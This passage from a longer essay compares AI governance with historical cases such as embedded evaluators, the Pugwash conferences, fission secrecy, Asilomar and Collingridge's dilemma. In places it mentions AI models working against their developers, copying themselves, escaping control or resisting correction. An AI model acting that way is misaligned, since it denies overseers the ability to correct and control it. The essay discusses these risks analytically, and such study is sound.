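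Anthropic normally withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR staff outside the team cannot see its work. This is a commercial version of the conflict between transparency and security. Anthropic has handled it through contracts, whereas Daley would want technical barriers.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

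Like IAEA inspectors, these evaluators work on site and compare what they find with what the owner claims. But they are there by invitation, whereas Iran had a legal duty to admit inspectors, and when it refused, the IAEA could report it to its board and the UN Security Council. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties.

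Anthropic itself compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators that can give orders place examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Embedded evaluators are therefore poor evidence of borrowing from nuclear safeguards.

Evaluators also have no equivalent of a significant quantity to look for. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators therefore depend heavily on frank conversations with staff, which may be hard to get. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real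 reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

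## Pugwash and diplomacy by scientists

In the mid-1950s, when the American and Soviet governments could barely hold a serious conversation about nuclear weapons, a group of scientists decided to hold one themselves. Their meetings, the Pugwash conferences, were an early form of Track II diplomacy, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially alongside their governments' negotiations.

### How the conferences worked

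Bertrand Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto aloud in London on 9 July 1955, less than three months after Einstein's death. Its eleven signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the world in "universal peril" and asked scientists to meet. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how Russell, a staunch anti-communist, worked on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist.

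The meeting took two years to arrange. The organisers had planned to hold it in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate, to pay for everything if they met in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

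The organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, lists 22 scientists at the July 1957 meeting. Seven were American and three were Soviet. Kraft and Sachse count four Soviet participants, probably because they include Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Scientific Russia, a science news site, lists him alongside the three Soviet scientists.

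In December 1957 the founders set up a "Continuing Committee" of five, which chose the delegates, often on a member's personal recommendation. Anyone who had attended once counted as a "Pugwashite", but an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. Delegates came as private individuals. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who ran the organisation from 1959 to 1973, described them as "representing nobody but ourselves". Delegates could not tell outsiders who had said what.

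A conference usually lasted three to five days. Delegates read each other's papers beforehand and argued about them around a table, much as at an academic meeting. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks and filled the evenings with concerts and cocktail parties. *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, an account the physicist drafted in August 1957, singles out the informal discussions, in which a man could answer with a frown or a smile without saying anything.

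Pugwash's founders claimed that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, and think the leaders mostly knew it. Delegates regularly took their own bloc's position, especially during a crisis. The myths were still useful because they gave scientists a reason to come and to return after a bad meeting.

Ideas reached the two governments by different routes. Soviet delegates belonged to their country's scientific and political elite, and some had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and his American colleague Eugene Rabinowitch were outsiders at home and depended on better-connected friends. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used the term "paradox of state strength" to describe how scientists in a centralised dictatorship had less freedom to criticise the government but easier access to its leaders.

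Western governments became more interested after a 1960 conference in Moscow and began to send people they trusted. The guests came to include Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

### The case that experts changed policy

The best-known argument for the influence of experts on arms control is mostly about what happened before anyone attended Pugwash. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts on a policy problem who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

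The political scientist Emanuel Adler started from the fact that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Generals and presidents had no experience to draw on, so their expectations depended unusually heavily on theory produced by a fairly small group of strategists and scientists.

One of them was Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His studies of how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles made vulnerability the central problem for strategists there. In 1957, as staff director of a government study of civil defence, Wiesner concluded that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. Together, these findings suggested that each side should protect its missiles and leave its cities open to attack, which is the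 logic of the 1972 treaty.

Many senior officers found this odd, because it suggested that perhaps they should not aim at Soviet forces. The theory still gained support in Washington, partly because scientists who held it sat on the president's advisory committee. Adler described the process as a kind of evolution in which experts produced several competing ideas, the American government selected one as the basis for negotiation, and that idea then spread to the Soviet Union and survived in a treaty.

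In a passage from his conclusion, reproduced in the reading notes *Adler* (2008), Adler wrote that the experts helped to work out American bargaining positions for the missile-defence talks. He also credited them with proposing ways to verify an agreement and conditions for leaving one, and with passing arms control ideas to the Soviet Union. Pugwash mattered for this last step. Kraft and Sachse report that Adler compared it to a "switchboard" that connected experts in different countries.

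When American leaders urged limits on missile defence in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. But five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Bernd Kubbig studied the part that Pugwash and a related Soviet–American study group played in the treaty, and called the scientists "icebreakers".

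Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examined how Pugwash, and later an international movement of doctors against nuclear war, gave people outside the Soviet leadership a way to influence it. His argument complements Adler's, because an American theory could affect Soviet policy only if someone in Moscow could pass it up to the leadership.

The test ban negotiations are an unusually clear example of an idea passing from scientists to governments. American and Soviet governments disagreed about how many foreign inspectors would be needed to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. At the Pugwash conference in London in 1962, scientists from both countries suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations, which became known as "black boxes". Nikita Khrushchev took up the suggestion in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two sides still could not agree on inspections, so the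 1963 treaty left underground tests legal and did not use the black boxes.

### Reasons for doubt

Soviet delegates were answerable to their government. Kraft and Sachse write that the communist states picked people they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Moscow saw Pugwash as a way to advance its own interests. If a Soviet scientist began to speak in favour of limiting missile defences, the Americans would have found it hard to tell whether an American colleague had persuaded him or the Kremlin had sent him to find out how Washington would respond.

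Western delegates had the opposite problem. Their governments often suspected them of being naive or of working for the communists, and American foundations were reluctant to fund them. The American group eventually broke with Eaton because he had become too friendly with Khrushchev. The founders avoided the word "peace" where they could because many people in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda.

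The test ban also had other causes. Public anger about radioactive fallout had already pushed President Eisenhower's administration to make ending nuclear tests a priority. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between them from October 1962 to August 1963. Even with complete records, it would be hard to say how much Pugwash contributed to the ban.

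The records are far from complete, because members preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone and governments still keep many nuclear papers secret. The organisation's own history says that it played "useful background roles" in treaties from the test ban of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the organisation has an obvious interest in claiming credit. Testimony from Mikhail Gorbachev and the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt is stronger evidence because both were in a position to receive the advice, though retired politicians tend to speak generously of people who campaigned for peace.

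Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about Pugwash's influence and treat its long life as one sign that it was useful. Its survival shows that scientists, funders and some governments thought the meetings worth having, but an organisation can last for decades without influencing any government.

Adler's evidence is better than this, because he traced a particular theory from its authors to a treaty. But it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that Soviet planners worked out for themselves that missile defences would be expensive and that the Americans could overwhelm them with more warheads. Evangelista himself held that the thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 made a dialogue between scientists politically possible. Experts probably mattered most by giving leaders who already wanted some agreement a workable idea of what to agree on. There is much less evidence that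 they made leaders want one.

### How this history reached AI governance

This borrowing is well documented. Remco Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), a reading list on AI and international security, has a section on the role of scientists and experts in arms control. In it, he assigns Adler's article and recommends Evangelista's book for further study. He explained that scientists and industry would probably be central to any mutual restraint in AI. The list grew out of a two-week research camp at Yale in May 2018, and he thanked Dafoe, Brundage, Jade Leung and Matthijs Maas for their suggestions. Dafoe's agenda, which also cites Adler, came out that August.

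Maas also drew on Adler's work in his 2019 article on military AI. Hatz found that several writers turn to expert communities, along with norms and openness between militaries, when they doubt that anyone could verify a formal agreement on AI.

Others saw Adler's history as a model for themselves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum links to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* and recommends the article as evidence that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. The post describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community". The comparison leaves out how close the arms controllers already were to the state. Many had worked in wartime weapons laboratories or on military studies, and Adler, in his notes, describes such experience as a useful qualification for a scientific adviser.

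### When rivals share safety technology

Diplomacy by scientists can aim to help a rival avoid accidents, not only to secure a treaty. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and with China. Ding found that success depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. A government can pass on a simple idea in a document or a speech, but a complex system requires engineers from both sides to work together for some time, and each side may learn things that the other wanted to hide.

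A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The principle is easy to explain, but helping to fit one to an actual warhead could reveal how the warhead works. Ding considers an equivalent for AI. Without revealing any secrets, a company could tell a foreign competitor that no single employee should be able to copy its most powerful model. Jointly developing a test for deception in such a model would be riskier if the foreign researchers needed access to the model.

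Weapons scientists from different countries can work together, but politics can easily end their cooperation. Scientists from American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese colleagues from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005, on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. To reduce the risk of leaks, they discussed general methods and not weapon designs. The Chinese exchange ended amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian cooperation in the 1990s, credits networks of scientists with supporting such programmes but notes that many of them eventually faltered.

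### A Pugwash for AI?

The closest counterpart to the early Pugwash conferences is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the dialogues. Participants in the first meeting called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and on governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level.

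At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants recalled that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to help avert a nuclear catastrophe. They also proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. At a third meeting, in Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

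These dialogues publish more than Pugwash did. The early conferences also issued statements, but their main purpose was to get ideas quietly to officials. It is therefore easy to learn what the AI scientists asked for, though hard to trace what they achieved. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial meetings may have helped, but, as with the test ban, the timing doesn't prove that they did.

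Adler's four conditions give a more exact test of the analogy:

| What members of the community share | American arms controllers around 1960 | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Preventing nuclear war while keeping the ability to deter one | Most want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much progress to give up for it |
| **Beliefs about causes** | Weapons that cannot survive an attack tempt both sides to strike first | No agreement on whether very capable AI would escape human control |
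| **Standards of evidence** | Physics, game theory and numerical studies of vulnerability | Experiments on existing models, with little agreement on what they imply about future ones |
| **A common policy** | Stable deterrence with negotiated limits | Several rival policies, from a worldwide halt to a faster race |

AI researchers do badly on this test, but the arms controllers were less united than they appear in the table. Adler described them as several factions with some common ground against their rivals, who included strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won and campaigners who wanted to abolish the weapons. Some scientists who preferred disarmament backed arms control only as a temporary measure. AI researchers may not need a consensus either, if one faction can agree on a proposal that both governments find useful.

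The second row of the table is harder to dismiss. Physicists disagreed about what to do with the hydrogen bomb, but after the first test in 1952 nobody could seriously deny that it worked, and a Soviet delegate who doubted an American estimate of blast damage could redo the calculation. AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger exists, so a Chinese official who doubts that AI could escape control can find distinguished scientists in China or the United States who agree with him.

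The employers are also different. Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for competing firms and own shares whose value depends on the outcome, so they can hardly claim to represent only themselves.

Evangelista's paradox suggests that this may not be fatal. In some ways a researcher at a leading AI company resembles a Soviet academician, with quick access to decision-makers but limited freedom to contradict them in public. A university professor is more like Rotblat. Pugwash needed both kinds of people, and its founders accepted the state's hold over the Soviet delegates because it came with access to the Kremlin. Organisers of AI talks could accept company employees for the same reason, provided everyone discounts what they say accordingly. Chinese participants with close ties to their government present the same trade-off.

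An AI dialogue also needs people in each country who will take up its ideas. In Adler's account, Pugwash passed on a theory that American experts had already developed and had largely persuaded their own government to accept. Without such a theory, a dialogue has little to pass on. Agreement among experts within each country is therefore at least as important as friendship between experts from different countries.

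"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, is a public appeal for restraint, so it resembles the manifesto of 1955 more than the private conferences that followed. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, which is official diplomacy. Pugwash operated between public appeals and official diplomacy, and such a forum might still be useful alongside an official channel. The first conference met two years after United Nations disarmament talks had resumed, and Western governments grew more interested in the scientists partly because those talks were going badly.

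## Scientists who held back research: fission secrecy, Asilomar and AI publication

In 1939 Leo Szilard, who later took part in the first Pugwash conference in 1957, asked his fellow physicists to stop publishing some of their results. In 1974 biologists went further and stopped a class of experiments until they could agree on safety rules. AI researchers have studied both episodes because they face similar choices about what to build and what to publish.

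### Szilard's campaign

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the energy would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the methods he then had in mind.

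In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

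By mid-March the Columbia group had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. After a long argument, Fermi went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends then sent to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

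Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that secrecy would work. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had already reported that fission releases neutrons. Joliot-Curie, who later worked with Bertrand Russell on the 1955 manifesto, believed in open science. His team also feared that rivals would publish first and that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power.

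Szilard had handled the French badly. In February he had told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. A press report then wrongly suggested that an American group had made the French discovery first. The pact looked to the French like the private project of two refugees.

In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. His team's next paper estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the Columbia group released its own papers.

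Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that pointed the way to plutonium. A senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

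After France fell to Germany, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the alarm to persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Scientists who would have refused a few months earlier now agreed. His committee of physicists circulated the sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and planned to publish them later with their original dates. The US government took no part in this.

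### What the secrecy achieved

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report for GovAI, is less sure. Soviet physicists published a correct value for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Secrecy also led the Soviets to guess that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in the journals.

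Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty on superintelligence. She asked whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and what that might imply for AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI added that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions.

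This is a clear case of borrowing, and it included some contact with science and technology studies. Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* records an April 2014 conversation with a scholar in that field who specialises in nuclear secrecy.

Even after the physicists accepted secrecy, Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the American and British projects. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He used this history to answer people who had suggested building more powerful AI first and working out safety just before it reached general intelligence. Ord argued that by then even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it and almost no time left for safety. He concluded that safety research has to go on alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

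Ord recognises that the Soviet Union was unusually good at spying and had many communist sympathisers to recruit. The example is also limited because losing secrets did not cost the Americans their whole lead. Spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to find uranium and build factories, and it tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. A company that steals an idea about AI also needs chips to use it, but one that steals a finished model has the product itself. Ord's warning is therefore more convincing about stolen models than about stolen ideas.

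### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar rules

In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to after another scientist objected that the bacteria might spread to people. The following year Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Worried biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and in July 1974 its committee, chaired by Berg, called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

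As far as Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, could establish, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to risk:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| **Low** | Restricted entry, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that might release droplets |
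| **Moderate** | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and host organisms that survive poorly outside it |
| **High** | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of everything that leaves |
| **Too dangerous for the time being** | No experiments, for example with DNA from the most dangerous germs |

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines that scientists had to follow to receive NIH funding. Companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 few restrictions remained.

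The dangers that scientists feared turned out to be close to non-existent, so Asilomar can't be credited with averting a disaster. It did improve safety in laboratories, where many newcomers from other fields had never learned to handle microbes. Grace doubted that it would have been enough against a much worse threat. If a germ escapes once a month, new precautions might halve the chance of escape. That would halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches, but it would delay the destruction caused by a civilisation-ending germ by only about a month.

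Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety on features that make such work look unpromising. In both cases the risk was new and hard to assess, and mistakes could be too harmful to rely on trial and error. But in 1975 eminent biologists led the effort, and the dangers were already present. In 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risks, which seemed at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since narrowed. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

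### Who defined the problem

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Scholars of science and technology studies have criticised the conference for this, among other things. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) takes its title from Ben Hurlbut, who argued that a shared public idea of the good, and not just the people who stand to profit, should shape a technology. At Asilomar the public could accept or reject the experts' view of safety but had no say in what the experts discussed. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff later called for a global observatory on gene editing to bring in a wider range of views.

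Berg argued that the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. In his view, the pause gave them time to do so, and their openness won public trust. This is a good defence when the concern is laboratory accidents. Leaving out weapons probably did little harm, since no laboratory code could have restrained the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on making them. But Berg's argument does not answer Hurlbut's objection, because a laboratory can be perfectly safe and still develop something that most people don't want.

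Commerce is a more serious obstacle to repeating Asilomar. Boyer and Stanley Cohen's method led to the first biotechnology patent, and a large industry followed. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation. Several of the original organisers attended a meeting in 2000 which concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial interests.

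A 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar discussed weapons as well as AI, and its participants compiled a series of reports. One of the organisers writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking of 1975 equated physical containment with safety. That approach does not necessarily work for organisms intended for release, such as modified crops. Most AI models are also built for release, so rules for the laboratory cover only part of the risk.

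### Asilomar for AI

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Its January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2017) describes as a sequel, produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that the institute borrowed its approach from the 1975 Asilomar conference, including the closed guest list and the principles written by experts. The choice of venue supports their argument, but it doesn't show how closely anyone had studied the 1975 conference.

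The 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI lacked much of what made the first Asilomar effective. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they can meet to resolve the issues. Nobody had stopped any AI research before the 2017 meeting, and no funding body made the resulting principles a condition of its grants. Only in March 2023 did the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the meeting, ask developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but the leading companies carried on. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) likens both the principles and the letter to the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering, though only the letter asked anyone to stop.

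Blue and Hogan also complain that the 2017 meeting dwelt on speculative dangers and left out leading critics of the harm AI was already doing. Their objection to the guest list holds even if the speculative dangers are real. The old criticism about neglecting weapons doesn't apply to the 2017 principles, which warned against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Berg's warning about corporate science applies fully, since companies already employed many of the leading researchers.

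Publication was also on the agenda. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Nick Bostrom spoke at Asilomar about the role of openness, soon after publishing on the subject. Two years later, in February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied the risks, and the full model in November.

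OpenAI's announcement acknowledged a debt to biotechnology and cybersecurity by mentioning their long-running debates about responsible publication, though it did not credit Asilomar in particular. The staged release was closer to Szilard's 1939 plan, in which a few trusted laboratories would see results before everyone else, though there is no sign that OpenAI took the idea from him. It met the same difficulty as his plan in August 2019, when two Brown University graduates announced that they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

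### Restricted release in 2026

By 2026 companies were limiting some of their models' capabilities to selected users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the company plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

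Matching precautions to levels of risk resembles the Asilomar rules, and in this case there is some evidence of borrowing. In 2023 Anthropic said it had loosely modelled its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which derive from the 1976 guidelines.

But a restricted release is very different from the 1974 pause. Berg and his colleagues stopped before doing the experiments that worried them, whereas OpenAI had already built Astra when it limited access. OpenAI also sets the levels for a product it sells, while the biologists had to satisfy a public funder. A restricted release needs nobody else's consent, so no one can block it the way Joliot-Curie blocked the physicists' plan for secrecy, but a competitor can make it pointless by releasing an equally capable model without the limits.

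## Science and technology studies and responsible innovation

The physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974 had to choose precautions before they knew how large the danger was. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) have argued for decades about whether anyone can steer a new technology at that stage, and who should do it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little then about the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have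 predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, changing cars meant changing the many other things that depended on them.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change. He advised developers to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes soon come to light, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations.

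Flexibility usually costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can meet its expected demand for electricity with one large power station for $8 billion or forty small ones for $10 billion. If only half the demand appears, a country building small stations can stop after twenty and spend $5 billion. If the chance of this shortfall is p, the small stations cost 10 − 5p billion dollars on average, which is less than the large station's $8 billion when p is above 40%.

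Croy objected that this kind of choice needs an estimate of p, which Collingridge had said no one could make while a technology was new. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. He treated long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure as signs of inflexibility, and found them in nuclear power, tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. This helps to identify the flexible option but doesn't show that its flexibility justifies its disadvantages. Croy's more modest advice, to include some corrigible options among those under development, is easier to defend.

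The test gives different results for different decisions about AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them, so they cannot be recalled. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which kept the decision about publishing the full model open for nine months.

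AI safety researchers have used "corrigibility" since about 2015 to mean something different, that an AI system does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Both uses express the hope that people can fix mistakes they failed to foresee. The word is ordinary, if rare, English for being correctable, so its appearance in both fields is not evidence of borrowing.

Collingridge also explained why people often fail to correct a technology even after its faults are known. Experts who work for the organisations that promote it tend to be too optimistic. Electricity planners can fall into what he called the "hedging circle". They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build for it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears to come true. Companies building datacentres for AI could make the same mistake, although use would also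 rise if their forecasts were sound.

### Whose purposes does a technology serve?

Collingridge worried that society might lose control of technology, while the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked who benefited from its design. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) discusses about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to a biography of their builder, Robert Moses, he wanted to keep out twelve-foot buses and so keep poor and black New Yorkers away from his public beach, Jones Beach.

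The story of the bridges became one of the most repeated in STS, but the evidence for it is poor. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual. He found that it rested largely on the biographer's interviews with an engineer and a regional planner, and the planner was speaking almost half a century after the event. New York also barred buses from its parkways, so Moses hardly needed low bridges to keep them out. Joerges traced how later writers embellished the story. One of them turned Moses into an architect and made his parkways the only roads to the beach.

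Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Plant breeders also produced harder, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. Winner argued that a publicly funded university had worked for decades on problems that mattered to large growers, though nobody had plotted against the small farmers.

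He also considered the more troublesome possibility that some technologies require a particular kind of politics however people design them. He quoted the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who feared that only a totalitarian state might be able to rely on nuclear power safely. The draft treaty on superintelligence raises a milder version of this worry, since it would have governments monitor chips and restrict research for decades.

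Trevor Pinch, who later wrote a conference paper with Dafoe, and Wiebe Bijker asked how a design comes to seem like the obvious one. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they used the bicycle to show that a device can mean different things to different groups, which they called "interpretative flexibility". The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s appealed to athletic young men. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists other groups whose views a historian should study, including women cyclists, manufacturers and people who opposed cycling.

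The argument over a design ends in "closure", when the groups that matter consider their problems solved. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. Sporting cyclists did not mind the vibration, but they accepted the tyre when it proved faster, according to the university course notes *The Social Construction*. Rosen writes in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that the process took nineteen years, after which people took for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a diamond frame, air tyres and a chain-driven back wheel.

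This method works well when many groups can buy, reject or complain about a product, but it is weaker on people who have no say. The tomato pickers, for example, would be easy to overlook in a study of the farmers and engineers who agreed on the harvester. Winner later criticised such studies for leaving some groups out, and *The Social Construction of Technology* argues that researchers had paid too little attention to the economic and organisational structures that shape designs.

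Sheila Jasanoff studied how knowledge and social order form together, which she called "co-production". One of her cases is the British rule on research with human embryos. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit of 14 days, around the time that a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. The streak was a visible marker, but biological evidence could not settle when an embryo deserves protection. The committee needed a clear limit that Parliament could accept, and the marker made its choice look less arbitrary. After Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, the limit determined which stages of development British scientists could study in the laboratory.

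Limits on the computing used to train AI could work in a similar way. If governments wrote a limit of 10²⁴ operations into a treaty, developers would count operations, researchers would look for ways to do more below the limit, and officials would know most about the models above it, even though no fact about AI makes that number the point where danger begins.

### Dafoe's defence of determinism

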